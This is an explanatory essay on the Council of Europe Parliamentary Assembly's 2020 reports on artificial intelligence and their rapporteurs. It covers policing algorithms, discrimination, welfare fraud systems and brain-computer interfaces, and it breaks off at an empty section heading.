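# The rapporteurs behind the Council of Europe Parliamentary Assembly's 2020 reports on artificial intelligence

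## The seven reports, their authors and what a rapporteur does

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union and covers more of the continent. In 2020 it had 47 member states, including Turkey, Russia and the United Kingdom. Its main treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) consists of members of the national parliaments. On 22 October 2020 the Assembly adopted thirteen texts on artificial intelligence (AI), based on seven reports. Each report had one rapporteur, the parliamentarian who drafted it.

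The Assembly cannot make law, but it can press governments through non-binding resolutions and recommendations. A resolution states the Assembly's own position, usually with requests to member states or national parliaments. A recommendation goes to the Committee of Ministers, where representatives of the member governments take the organisation's decisions. In its 2020 resolution *Justice by algorithm*, the Assembly called on member states to pass national laws on AI in policing and criminal justice and to keep a register of every AI application in the public sector. In the recommendation of the same title, it asked the Committee of Ministers only to take the serious potential impact on human rights into account when assessing whether Europe needed a legal framework for AI.

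Ministers may do little with such a request, though they do not always ignore it. Schennach (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and labour markets*, recalled that they had accepted one Assembly proposal on business and human rights. They had agreed to consider whether revising their existing guidance was feasible and advisable.

The table follows the order of debate. The names, groups and committees match the speakers' list that ALDE (2020), the Assembly's liberal group, drew up for the meeting.

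| Subject | Rapporteur | Country | Political group | Committee | Resolution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic governance of AI | Deborah Bergamini | Italy | European People's Party/Christian Democrats | Political Affairs and Democracy | 2341 | 2181 |
| Policing and criminal justice | Boriss Cilevičs | Latvia | Socialists, Democrats and Greens | Legal Affairs and Human Rights | 2342 | 2182 |
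| Discrimination | Christophe Lacroix | Belgium | Socialists, Democrats and Greens | Equality and Non-Discrimination | 2343 | 2183 |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Olivier Becht | France | Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe | Legal Affairs and Human Rights | 2344 | 2184 |
| Health care | Selin Sayek Böke | Turkey | Socialists, Democrats and Greens | Social Affairs, Health and Sustainable Development | none | 2185 |
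| Labour markets | Stefan Schennach | Austria | Socialists, Democrats and Greens | Social Affairs, Health and Sustainable Development | 2345 | 2186 |
| "Autonomous" vehicles | Ziya Altunyaldiz | Turkey | none | Legal Affairs and Human Rights | 2346 | 2187 |

Press coverage at the time was less exact. In *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention*, Leblanc counted five reports, each with a resolution and a recommendation.

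### From motion to adopted text

A report starts as a motion, a short paper asking the Assembly to take up a subject. According to the notice printed on *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sayek Böke, 2019), the Assembly does not debate motions, and they commit only the members who sign them. Members with very different politics can sign the same motion. For example, members ranging from the left to the conservatives, including Cilevičs, signed *Legal aspects of "autonomous" vehicles* (Altunyaldiz, Akbulut and colleagues, 2019).

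*Justice by algorithm* (Cilevičs, 2020) gives the dates of its own preparation, which took just over two years. Cilevičs tabled his motion on 26 September 2018. On 12 October it went to the Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights, which appointed him rapporteur on 21 January 2019. He presented an introductory memorandum that April. In November 2019 the committee met in Berlin and questioned two British academics. He had also planned to visit an English police force, but because of the pandemic he interviewed its officers by video instead. The committee unanimously adopted his draft resolution and draft recommendation on 9 September 2020, and the final vote took place six weeks later.

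Sayek Böke and Altunyaldiz also became rapporteurs on motions they had tabled themselves, but Schennach's committee tabled the motion on labour markets and chose him afterwards. Rapporteurs therefore often start out believing that their subject needs political attention, so it is not surprising when they reach that conclusion in their reports.

The Standing Committee, which has some 60 members, took the final vote on behalf of the whole Assembly. It acts in the Assembly's name between plenary sessions and consists of the President, the Vice-Presidents, and the chairs of the political groups, national delegations and committees. In October 2020 it met by videoconference in place of the usual autumn session. According to PACE's *‘Enlarged’ Standing Committee* (2020), every Assembly member could speak but only Standing Committee members could vote.

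A printed report has two parts with different authority. The draft texts come first, with footnotes that record the committee's vote. The explanatory memorandum follows, under the rapporteur's name and largely in the first person, and nobody votes on it. In his memorandum, for example, Cilevičs wrote that the standards for AI "would best be further defined in a specialised, binding instrument", but the recommendation that came out of his report does not request one. The preference for a binding instrument in criminal justice is therefore his personal position, not the Assembly's.

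A line in a resolution is weak evidence of what its rapporteur privately thought unless the memorandum supports it, because members can amend the draft and, once they have voted, the text is theirs. Cilevičs, though, described the draft texts as his own detailed proposals, and the Standing Committee changed little in his resolution beyond the wording.

### Health care, labour markets and vehicles

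Sayek Böke prepared her report by visiting the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva, attending conferences in Thessaloniki and at the OECD, and meeting the Council of Europe's bioethics staff. Her committee also heard an industrial engineer, Corinna Engelhardt-Nowitzki, and the Zurich bioethicist Effy Vayena. In *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sayek Böke (2020) argued that companies were putting medical AI into use faster than legislators could settle who was responsible for it. She was especially worried about bias, because poorer patients who rarely see a doctor leave few records for an algorithm to learn from. She thought patients seldom know enough to give meaningful consent, so governments had to make up for the loss of control with enforcement, sanctions and compensation. She misdescribed one case, writing that Google's purchase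 of DeepMind Health had unlawfully moved 1.6 million British patients' data to the United States. The 2017 ruling she cited concerned a London hospital trust that had given the records to DeepMind to test an app. She wanted binding rules, and her committee agreed, asking in its draft recommendation for a legal instrument on AI, preferably binding, such as a convention open to states outside the Council of Europe. In *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025), which drew on answers from 50 of the region's 53 member states, WHO/Europe warned that health services were still adopting AI without basic legal safety nets.

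Schennach made the Geneva visit with Sayek Böke and heard Engelhardt-Nowitzki at the same committee meeting. His committee also questioned Judith Pühringer of the Austrian organisation Arbeit plus, and he concluded from the exchange that neither civil society nor the social partners trusted the algorithms Austrian employment agencies had begun to use. On job losses, he cited both a well-known estimate that automation threatened 47% of American workers and the OECD's much lower estimate that 14% of jobs in its member countries were highly automatable and another 32% would change substantially. The ILO, he noted, had found little hard evidence of net losses so far. He therefore argued that governments should prepare for disruption they could not yet measure, and should steer AI towards work alongside people, with a human in charge of decisions. He wanted regulators to treat AI as "high-risk"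 whenever it is used in recruitment or affects workers' rights. He also wanted states to study a basic income and a robot tax, one version of which would tax the wage a person would have earned for the same work. He too called for a convention open to non-member states. The treaty that eventually followed does not directly regulate employment, as a later Council of Europe paper on AI and work acknowledges.

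Altunyaldiz relied on his committee's November 2019 meeting in Berlin, where it heard Theodora Hamsen of the German transport ministry, the computer scientist Sahin Albayrak and Connor Champ of the Law Commission in London. The pandemic stopped his planned visit to a research centre. *Legal aspects of "autonomous" vehicles* (Altunyaldiz, 2020) centres on a "responsibility gap". Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind. If an automated system was properly in control, the person in the seat was not driving and may have done nothing wrong. If the vehicle also worked as designed and as the regulations allowed, the manufacturer may have done nothing wrong either, so there can be nobody to prosecute for a death. The same problem affects compensation when it depends on proving fault, so he raised the option of strict liability, under which the owner or user pays regardless of fault. For driving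 offences, he described a Law Commission proposal to let a regulator penalise the company behind the system. He was the most reserved of the three about binding rules. He asked CAHAI, the committee then studying a legal framework for AI, to consider vehicles when it assessed the need for one, and his draft recommendation repeats the cautious wording of Cilevičs's draft almost exactly.

Altunyaldiz cites the case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in the United States in 2018. When he wrote, prosecutors had cleared Uber but might still charge the safety driver. They later charged her, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The outcome fits his account of existing law, in which a driver who has a duty to monitor the system remains liable for negligence. It does not settle the harder question of who is liable when nobody has to monitor the vehicle.

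### The common appendix and CAHAI

The reports share an appendix that lists ethical principles and describes AI as "computer-based systems that can perceive and derive data from their environment" and then process the data statistically to reach goals set in advance. People may write the rules for that processing, or the computer may work them out from large datasets, which is machine learning. Engineers call a system a "black box" when nobody can follow the resulting rules, but the term is also used for a system that its owner keeps secret. These problems need different remedies, because a court order to disclose the software would end the secrecy but wouldn't make the rules understandable. In 2020 the rapporteurs wrote that all existing AI was "narrow", meaning that each system did one defined task. General-purpose models have since made that untrue.

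The first of the five principles, transparency, means that a person can find out how a system works and how it reached its result. Justice and fairness rule out discrimination and require a way for people to challenge a result and obtain redress. Responsibility means that a human being must answer for any decision that affects someone's rights, and that the decision carries legal liability. Safety and security require a system to resist outside interference and not do things its makers never intended. Privacy requires personal data to be used in line with existing law, chiefly the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the Council of Europe's data protection convention.

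The rapporteurs based their claim that these five principles command wide agreement on a draft study that Marcello Ienca and Vayena wrote for CAHAI in March 2020. An earlier survey from Vayena's laboratory, which Sayek Böke summarised, also supports this claim. It covered 84 sets of AI guidelines, and the appendix's five principles were the most prominent, ahead of others such as freedom, trust, dignity and solidarity. But such a count shows only which words recur in guidelines, and these guidelines were not a representative sample of world opinion, because American and British bodies had produced more than a third of them and private companies about 23%. Sayek Böke conceded that "the devil is in the detail" and cited an objection from Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who argued that AI development, unlike medicine, lacks common aims, a professional tradition, proven ways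 to put principles into practice and strong accountability.

The Assembly used stronger language than the appendix, which refers to "extensive agreement". In the resolution on policing and in PACE's *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (2020), the Assembly presented the same five as headings for "universally accepted and applicable" principles. In PACE's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), it wanted them written into a future legal instrument.

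The appendix also says that safeguards should grow with the potential harm to the public interest and to individual rights, from voluntary company charters for the least sensitive uses to binding law for the most sensitive. Developers should build protection in from the start, with a human rights impact assessment. To justify binding law, a rapporteur who accepted this rule had to show that the field was sensitive, not just that a system used AI. This helps to explain why so much of each memorandum is about the harm a wrong decision can do.

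The reports' immediate audience was CAHAI, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Committee of Ministers had set it up in September 2019 to examine whether a legal framework for the design, development and application of AI was feasible, and what it might contain. Governments and the Assembly were represented on it, and companies, civil society groups and researchers took an unusually large part. At its first meeting, in November 2019, CAHAI decided that its feasibility study should map AI's risks and opportunities, including its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It expected to adopt the study in December 2020.

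The October vote therefore came at about the last point when it could still be useful. Cilevičs wrote that the Assembly's recommendations would guide CAHAI first in that mapping and then in judging whether a binding international framework was needed. The reports did not begin with this purpose, since the motions behind his report and the three on health care, labour markets and vehicles all predate CAHAI. CAHAI also already knew the five principles, having commissioned the study behind them. The rapporteurs could give it evidence from particular fields about where AI might do serious harm, and political backing for rules if it decided to propose them.

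## Cilevičs and Lacroix on automated decisions about people

Boriss Cilevičs and Christophe Lacroix both wrote about systems that sort people, for example by deciding which suspects can avoid prosecution or which welfare claimants may be committing fraud. Cilevičs, who had represented Latvia in the Assembly since 1999, covered the police and the criminal courts. Lacroix, a Belgian socialist and, according to his OECD biography, a former budget minister of Wallonia, covered discrimination by companies and public authorities.

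### Why Cilevičs wanted binding law

Cilevičs began with the internet. In 1996 the American writer John Perry Barlow told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Cilevičs argued that internet companies adopted the same attitude, and that until recently national authorities failed or refused to challenge them. He quoted Paul Nemitz, who blamed this failure for harms including mass surveillance, incitement to hatred and the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Nemitz was hardly neutral, since he was a senior European Commission official who had worked on the EU's data protection law.

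Cilevičs answered people who thought it too early to regulate AI by arguing, again following Nemitz, that academics and idealists had built the early internet, whereas the most powerful internet companies had largely controlled AI from the outset. He concluded that legislators knew enough about the technology and the companies to ask whether voluntary ethics codes would be enough. This reasoning suits social media better than policing, since none of his three main examples came from those companies. PredPol grew out of a project between the University of California and the Los Angeles police, Durham Constabulary in England developed HART with Cambridge researchers, and COMPAS belongs to a specialist American firm, Equivant.

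He also wrote that people generally trust a technology if it brings benefits and is safe and well regulated, so governments that want to introduce AI with the public's consent need effective regulation, though regulation alone isn't enough. This is doubtful as a prediction, because by his own account the public took up the internet while governments did little to regulate it. It is more plausible as a claim about what consent means, since people who don't know that a system is rating them can't have agreed to it.

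Cilevičs also wanted the rules to be the same across as many countries as possible, because otherwise, he warned, companies would go "ethics shopping" and move their work to places with lower standards. Opponents of regulation use the same worry to argue against any rules, and harmonising the rules is a reasonable answer. But the danger is smaller for police software than for most products, because a police force can't relocate and its own country's law governs how it uses a tool, no matter where the supplier developed it.

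Cilevičs's best argument comes late in the memorandum and is specific to criminal justice. The state can search, arrest and imprison people, and the European Convention on Human Rights already sets strict conditions on these powers through the rights to liberty and to a fair trial. Cilevičs accepted that the Convention applies to AI, but he wanted a specialised, binding instrument because he thought AI was so unusual that it was unclear what the existing standards required. He did not want the same rules for every system, and in the October debate he contrasted one that recommends hotels with one that recommends bail, according to the minutes of PACE (2020).

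### PredPol, HART and COMPAS

PredPol forecast where and when crimes would occur, so that police could patrol there. Cilevičs objected that it could confirm its own predictions. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but the police have always patrolled one more heavily, so they record more offences there. The software learns from two to five years of those records and predicts more crime there. The force then sends more patrols, officers record more offences, and the new records go into the next daily update.

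The company used only the type, place and time of each crime, and said that leaving out ethnic and social data removed any risk to civil rights. Cilevičs answered that place can stand in for ethnicity, especially if the police had singled out an area because of who lived there. He called the result "tech-washing" because it makes an old prejudice look like an objective calculation. He did not mention that the feedback loop is strongest for offences that officers find by looking, such as drug possession, and weaker for burglaries, which victims report wherever the patrols are.

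Cilevičs presented the evidence on effectiveness fairly. Kent Police in England paid £100,000 a year for PredPol from 2012 to 2018. Street crime reportedly fell by 6% during a four-month trial, but the force later said it was hard to show that the predictions had reduced crime. In 2023, journalists at The Markup compared more than 23,000 PredPol predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there, and fewer than one in 200 matched.

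The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) rated people instead of places. Durham police trained it on data from 104,000 people arrested over five years, and used it to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending within two years. Those rated medium risk could join the Checkpoint programme instead of being prosecuted. They signed a four-month contract and got help with the causes of their offending.

Such a tool can make a "dangerous error", giving a low rating to someone who goes on to commit a serious offence, or a "cautious error", giving a high rating to someone who would not have committed one. Durham chose a version that made more cautious errors in return for fewer dangerous ones. The police therefore decided, when they set up the software, how many people should be wrongly rated high to prevent one serious crime. Durham's chief constable said that people should worry if courts used HART,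 but that his force used it to reduce reoffending. Cilevičs replied that a person wrongly rated high would still lose the chance of Checkpoint and could end up in pre-trial detention.

Officers made the final decision, but Cilevičs doubted this was much protection when budget cuts left them little time to disagree with the software. He also criticised the data. In 2017 Durham tried to rely less on postcodes by adding marketing profiles from the credit-checking company Experian, with categories such as "disconnected youth" and "Asian heritage". Durham dropped the profiles in 2018, reportedly to save money, and has since stopped using HART.

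American courts and prisons use COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica studied it in 2016 and found that it made mistakes about equally often for black and white defendants, but of different kinds. Among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. White defendants more often got a low rating and then reoffended.

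An invented example with 100 people in each group shows how this can happen.

| Rating and outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended | 30 | 15 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 10 | 5 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 20 | 25 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 40 | 55 |

The tool is wrong about 30 people in each group. But in group A, 10 of the 50 people who did not reoffend (20%) had a high rating, compared with 5 of 60 (about 8%) in group B.

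The same table helps explain the rebuttal by Anthony Flores, Christopher Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel. In both groups, three out of four people with a high rating reoffended, so a high rating means the same thing for both. The three researchers argued that COMPAS was unbiased in roughly this sense, and they also criticised ProPublica's statistics and how it had reported them. Mathematicians have since proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, a tool whose high ratings are equally reliable for both groups cannot also make both kinds of mistake equally often in each.

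Cilevičs acknowledged the rebuttal and then quoted Flores against it. Flores had said that what looked like bias was "not in the tool — it's in the system". Cilevičs considered this another case of tech-washing, and thought the harm to individuals was "much the same however the problem is described". He is right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the description. A supplier can correct a tool that misjudges one group. If the tool accurately reproduces unequal arrests, the police have to change, or someone has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept. Cilevičs quoted a commentator who wanted legislators, judges and the public to have a say in that choice, but the resolution calls for fairness without specifying a measure of it.

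American reformers were losing confidence in such tools too. The Pretrial Justice Institute had promoted them as a way to stop jailing people who could not afford bail. It reversed its position in July 2020 because the proportions of black and white detainees had hardly changed, even though fewer people were in detention.

Cilevičs also gives an example that looks much less threatening, in which Dutch police use AI to find old, unsolved cases that new forensic methods might solve. It still caused a legal problem, because the police had to keep some data for longer than the law allowed. The police chief restricted access to the data, and the Dutch government accepted the breach. Cilevičs doubted that this was compatible with data protection law.

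Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned part of what worried him, namely predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not generally cover forecasts about places, so a system like PredPol would fall outside it. HART would be harder to classify, because it relied mostly on criminal records and an officer made the decision. The Act does not bind police in Britain or the United States.

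### The British experts behind the resolution

The committee questioned two academics in Berlin, Michael Veale of University College London and Marion Oswald of Northumbria University. They proposed a national register of AI systems in the public sector. They also wanted checks on cumulative effects, since several systems used one after another might do much more harm than each would alone. They wanted a police force to be able to examine and test a system where it is used, and to reject commercial products that do not allow this. The resolution includes all three ideas.

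Veale warned that when budgets are tight, companies selling AI can end up defining a social problem as whatever their product can solve. He concluded that public bodies need their own experts who can say no. The resolution calls for such experts and for policy goals that are not limited to what AI can do. At least seven of its 13 requests to member states follow suggestions that Cilevičs attributed to Veale or Oswald.

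Oswald was also close to much of Cilevičs's other evidence. She had co-written the review of HART that he relied on, and one of her co-authors was the police officer who led the project. The review led to ALGO-CARE, a checklist for assessing whether a police algorithm is, for example, lawful, accurate and open to challenge. Oswald sat on the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's ethics committee, which used the checklist and which Cilevičs presented as the leading example of oversight. Jamie Grace, who had also co-written the HART review, was a member too. Cilevičs disclosed Oswald's membership in a footnote, and she told him that the committee was not a perfect solution. But most of what he knew about how well it worked came from its members and the police force it advised.

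The committee is about as diverse and open as one could ask of an advisory body. Its advice doesn't bind the chief constable, but Cilevičs heard that the police had always followed it and that the committee had rejected several proposals. One project before it was the National Data Analytics Solution, which West Midlands Police led for nine forces. Its developers had used data on about five million people to pick out almost 1,400 indicators that could predict crime. They wanted to identify people likely to commit gun or knife offences.

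That model had failed before Cilevičs's report went to a vote. The developers had claimed that it was up to 75% accurate, but after they found and corrected a coding error, its accuracy fell below 20%. The ethics committee unanimously rejected the model in the summer of 2020. Cilevičs does not mention this, although it supports his view that such a committee can stop a bad system. He did consider the committee structurally weak, because a future commissioner could abolish it. In November 2025 the British government announced that it would abolish the commissioners in 2028.

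### Lacroix on discrimination that victims cannot prove

In the memorandum published by PACE, Lacroix wrote that a legal definition of AI that included all computer code would cover word processors, while one that listed today's techniques would soon be out of date. He proposed regulating systems by what they do, especially those that automatically select or rank people. He took the idea from Jonathan Frankle, a computer scientist who had spoken to an OECD group of parliamentarians in February 2020.

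His main premise was that data always carry the prejudices of the time and place that produced them. Amazon, for example, trained a recruiting tool on ten years of applications and abandoned it in 2018 because it was biased against women. A company's goal can also lead to discrimination. If showing homes for sale mostly to white users brings more clicks, an algorithm designed to maximise clicks will show them mostly to white users, even if no one told it to.

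Victims then have trouble proving what happened. Companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets and sometimes can't explain the results themselves. With online job advertisements, a woman usually can't even complain, because she doesn't know what the system showed to men.

Lacroix therefore recommended the shared burden of proof in the EU's equality directives, under which a claimant must establish facts that suggest discrimination and the other side must then prove that there was none. The resolution contains only a vaguer request that victims not face a "disproportionate" burden. Sharing the burden also does little for someone who has no such facts, which is one reason to strengthen equality bodies, the public agencies that support victims of discrimination, as he also proposed. According to PACE, Aydan Iyigüngör of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency told his first hearing about a method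 these bodies could use, in which an investigator feeds invented profiles into a system and compares how it treats them.

The Apple Card was a poor example for Lacroix's case. Soon after its launch in 2019, customers complained that it gave men far higher credit limits than women. Citing news reports and Twitter posts, Lacroix stated as fact that this happened to men and women in identical situations. In March 2021, New York's financial regulator reported that it had examined data that customers could not see, covering nearly 400,000 applicants, and found no unlawful discrimination. Spouses who shared their money could still have different credit histories. The regulator did criticise the poor explanations customers had received, which supports Lacroix's complaint about secrecy.

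### Welfare fraud and the arithmetic of Robodebt

Most of Lacroix's evidence about governments came from a hearing in December 2019 with Christiaan van Veen of New York University, who advised the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty. Van Veen described SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to look for welfare fraud. One pilot compared the records of 63,000 people on low-income benefits with their water use, to see who was secretly living with a partner. The pilot found 42 cases of fraud, which Lacroix called a success rate of 0.07%.

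The figure means that the authorities searched the data of 1,500 people for each fraud they found. That is relevant to whether the intrusion was proportionate, especially as nobody had suspected these people of anything. It does not show that the system was 99.93% wrong, because even a very accurate system would find few cases if fraud was rare. Judging its accuracy would require knowing how many people it flagged, how many of those were innocent and how many frauds it missed. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the SyRI legislation did not protect private life sufficiently and criticised the system's lack of transparency.

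Australia's "Robodebt" scheme did much greater damage. It spread the annual income held by the tax office evenly over the year, then compared the result with what people had reported to the welfare agency every fortnight. Suppose a man earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits. His A$13,000 would be averaged to A$500 in each of 26 fortnights, so he would appear to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while he was on benefits. People in his position had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes after the notice had gone to an old address.

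Lacroix wrote that the Australian authorities had tried to recover almost A$600 million, but by the time a court approved a settlement in 2021, the unlawful debts totalled about A$1.76 billion and had been raised against some 433,000 people. In 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". According to PACE's minutes of the October debate, Lacroix said that Australia and the United Kingdom together had cut €360 million in benefits, but the sum in his memorandum was what Australia alone had tried to claim back.

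Robodebt supports his proposal to regulate by function, because its central calculation needed no machine learning and a law limited to advanced AI would have missed it. Robodebt gives less support to the idea that governments lacked suitable rules. Averaging was already unlawful, and the Royal Commission found that officials had received legal advice saying so before the scheme began. Oversight failed. Lacroix asked that governments notify parliament before they deploy such a system and record it in a public register, which addresses this failure more directly than a new definition of discrimination would.

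In the debate, Lacroix wanted an independent expert body to check every AI system for discrimination before anyone used it. His resolution asks only for adequate testing, without specifying who should do it.

### What they asked of ministers, and what they did next

Both recommendations ask the Committee of Ministers only to take the risks "into account" when it assesses the need for a legal framework, which is European in Cilevičs's text and international in Lacroix's. The request is modest compared with the two memoranda, which call for international rules, and ministers could have complied with it and still decided against any new law. Nobody voted against any of the four texts. Cilevičs's resolution received 28 votes and his recommendation 29, while Lacroix's received 30 and 31.

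Cilevičs was well placed to follow up on his report. PACE's *Mr Boriss CILEVIČS (Latvia, SOC)* lists him as chair of the Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights from January 2020 to January 2022, so he chaired the committee when it adopted the report. He also belonged to its sub-committee on AI until he left the Assembly in January 2023, after his party had lost all its seats in the Latvian parliament. Little is on record of his work on AI in this period. In January 2021 he presented a report on a related problem, ethnic profiling by the police. In his speech, published in PACE's *Mr Boriss CILEVIČS*, he said that police across Europe were stopping people for identity checks only because of their race, colour or origin. Such stops are one source of the biased records he had warned about.

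Lacroix is still a member of the Assembly. He was its general rapporteur on the rights of LGBTI people from 2022 to 2024 and has sat on the AI sub-committee since October 2024, according to PACE's *Mr Christophe LACROIX (Belgium, SOC)*. The reports listed in his declaration of interests, Lacroix (2026), are about threats to journalists and human rights defenders in Azerbaijan and schooling for Ukraine's national minorities. Other members now draft texts on AI, including Marietta Karamanli of France, whose report for a PACE committee is about AI and the future of work. Speaking about AI and jobs on 1 October 2026, Lacroix rejected both the prediction that robots will destroy millions of jobs and the promise that AI will solve everything. He said that earlier technologies such as steam and electricity had transformed human work without ending it.

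## Becht on brain-computer interfaces and new rights for the mind

Olivier Becht wrote about devices that take data directly from the brain, whereas the systems that worried Cilevičs and Lacroix judge people from records such as arrests and benefit claims. Becht had worked in France's administrative judiciary and taught law at the University of Haute Alsace, according to his biography in the OECD's *Ministerial Meeting on Responsible Business Conduct*. In January 2019 he tabled a motion warning that computers might one day read, add or delete information in the human brain.

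### How a brain-computer interface works

In *The brain-computer interface*, Becht (2020) described the two components of a brain-computer interface as a device that records or stimulates brain activity and an algorithm called the decoder. The decoder extracts information from the recording or creates the signal for the stimulation. If a paralysed woman tries to move her hand, for example, electrodes pick up her brain activity, the decoder matches it with patterns from her earlier attempts, and a robotic arm carries out the movement.

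Non-invasive devices stay outside the skull. An electroencephalography (EEG) headset records electrical signals through the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow. Invasive devices require surgery. Some record from the surface of the brain or from inside it, while deep brain stimulation sends current into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease.

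Becht reported that non-invasive devices could handle only simple either-or choices. An MRI scanner took about one recording a second, while neurons fire about 100 times a second. The best implants had up to a thousand channels and monitored hundreds of neurons in a single area, but a general-purpose interface would need tens or hundreds of thousands of recording sites. The recordings also got worse as an implant aged, and scientists understood the brain too poorly to do more than roughly guess what a pattern of activity meant.

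The number of channels did not rise quickly. The implant that Elon Musk's company Neuralink first put in a person, in January 2024, had 1,024 electrodes. Decoders improved much more. Josh Chartier of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had told Becht that turning brain signals into speech might not work for people who had been unable to speak for a long time. But in 2023 a UCSF team reported that a woman who had lost her speech to a stroke 18 years earlier could communicate through an implant at 78 words a minute. Wearable devices are further behind. Atlantico's *Connexion cerveau-machine* (2026) reports that the researcher Damien Coyle thinks they could become common in five to ten years.

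### Three days in California

Becht visited California from 25 to 27 February 2020. At Berkeley he discussed reconstructing images from brain scans with the neuroscientist Jack Gallant. He also met Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, but the memorandum does not report any opinion of his. At Stanford he met the law professor Hank Greely and several researchers working on robotics and artificial sight and hearing. He talked to Luc Julia of Samsung about consumer products, Greg Corrado of Google about the uses and abuses of technology, and Alan Mardinly and Alex Feerst of Neuralink about their implant.

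Much of what Becht heard suggested that the issue was not urgent. Musk had said that Neuralink would help people achieve "a sort of symbiosis with artificial intelligence". Mardinly, the company's research director, said that this was a distant goal and that the immediate aim was to help patients, notably those with spinal cord injuries. Corrado expected people to keep using computers with their eyes, ears, fingers and voices. He saw no ethical risk in the brain-computer interfaces of the time, and Becht acknowledged that many of the others he met agreed. Becht therefore had to base his case mainly on what the technology might become.

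The pandemic then prevented a planned committee hearing, so three experts sent written contributions instead. They were Timothy Constandinou, an engineer at Imperial College London, David Winickoff of the OECD, and Marcello Ienca, a bioethicist at ETH Zurich. Winickoff supplied a classification of neurotechnologies by use and function. Ienca had also co-written the study behind the reports' common appendix.

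Ienca had the most influence. Becht cited at least four of his publications, and Ienca had proposed the report's new rights in 2017 with Roberto Andorno, a specialist in biomedical law at the University of Zurich. Ienca was therefore advising Becht on his own proposal. Becht named no patient or research volunteer among the people he consulted. In November 2026, participants in implant trials published their own ethical recommendations and claimed rights over their data, according to Entrevue's *Implants cérébraux en essais* (2026).

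### Why he wanted to act early

Becht started from the claim that people cannot consciously hide what their brain signals reveal. A suspect can refuse to answer a question, but if courts came to trust brain scans as lie detectors, the right not to incriminate oneself would offer little protection. Two companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, were already selling such tests, though courts had not accepted them. Becht also cited a study in which activity in a brain region linked to impulse control predicted which offenders would be rearrested.

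This is true of some signals but not of every interface. Chartier's system detected the conscious effort to move the mouth and throat, and Becht accepted that this made it less of a threat to privacy. Even decoding unspoken language can require cooperation. In 2023 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used fMRI to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers heard or imagined. They needed about 16 hours of recordings from each person, and volunteers could defeat the decoder by counting or by telling themselves a different story.

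He then argued that existing rights leave gaps. Freedom of thought allows people to think whatever they want, but in his view it presupposes a brain that can produce thoughts without interference. This argument is the least developed part of the memorandum. He did not go through the case law of the European Court of Human Rights to find a victim whom existing rights would not protect. He conceded that current devices might raise no concerns that clearly went beyond medical ethics and data protection law, though he thought the breaking point was "close".

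Becht did not want to wait because harm could occur before laws were in place. Ienca had argued that a technology becomes hard to change once it is widely used, and Becht thought some people would inevitably pursue harmful applications. DARPA, the American military research agency, had funded work on improving or impeding memory and on tailoring stories to the brain's responses. Experts in California told him that these projects were a long way from their goals, which DARPA often exaggerated on purpose.

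The use of brain scans in hiring is a more ordinary and stronger example. Owen Phillips, who ran a company that analysed brain scans, opposed letting employers demand them from job applicants but acknowledged that employers could use his technology for this. Corrado compared predicting people's abilities from scans to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. Employers can still reject people because of a worthless test, so the case for early rules does not depend on mind-reading ever working. However, this example supports rules on hiring and evidence more than it supports new human rights.

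Becht concluded that governments should regulate at once, probably through a mixture of ethical charters, binding rules and new rights, without holding back medical research. The resulting resolution, PACE's *The brain-computer interface* (2020), called for a human rights impact assessment before anyone used a new neurotechnology. The Assembly suggested giving brain data special protection, by analogy with the ban on trading in human organs. It also declared that only people acting from their "natural (as opposed to enhanced or symbiotic) consciousness" should make decisions in society. Read literally, this could cast doubt on the decisions of a patient whose implant treats depression, though the Assembly is very unlikely to have intended that.

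### The four neurorights

| Right | What it protects | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty | Control over one's own consciousness and thinking | An employer makes staff wear a headset that stimulates their brains to keep them alert |
| Mental privacy | Freedom from observation of one's mental processes without consent | A school scans children's brains to check whether they are paying attention |
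| Mental integrity | Freedom from harmful interference with the mind | A hacker takes over a patient's brain implant and causes severe distress |
| Psychological continuity | The sense of remaining the same person over time | A clinic changes a patient's personality through brain stimulation without her knowledge |

Cognitive liberty was proposed before the other three rights. Ienca's *On Neurorights* (2021) traced it to legal and ethical writing of the early 2000s. In 2017, he and Andorno had concluded that existing human rights were necessary but might not be sufficient. About half a year later, 25 researchers led by Rafael Yuste of Columbia University and Sara Goering published a similar appeal in *Nature* that also covered mental augmentation and bias. Becht shared Yuste's fear that wealth might divide people into the enhanced and the unenhanced, but none of the four rights addresses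 that.

Even supporters disagree about what the rights contain. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz thinks that cognitive liberty includes a right to enhance one's own mind. Andorno (2025), in *Analysis of the existing European human rights framework*, accepts only a right to refuse enhancement, because with a right to enhancement, public health services might have to pay for it and its users would gain an unfair advantage. The cost argument is weaker than the fairness argument, since a state can let people buy a device without having to supply it.

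### Whether existing rights are enough

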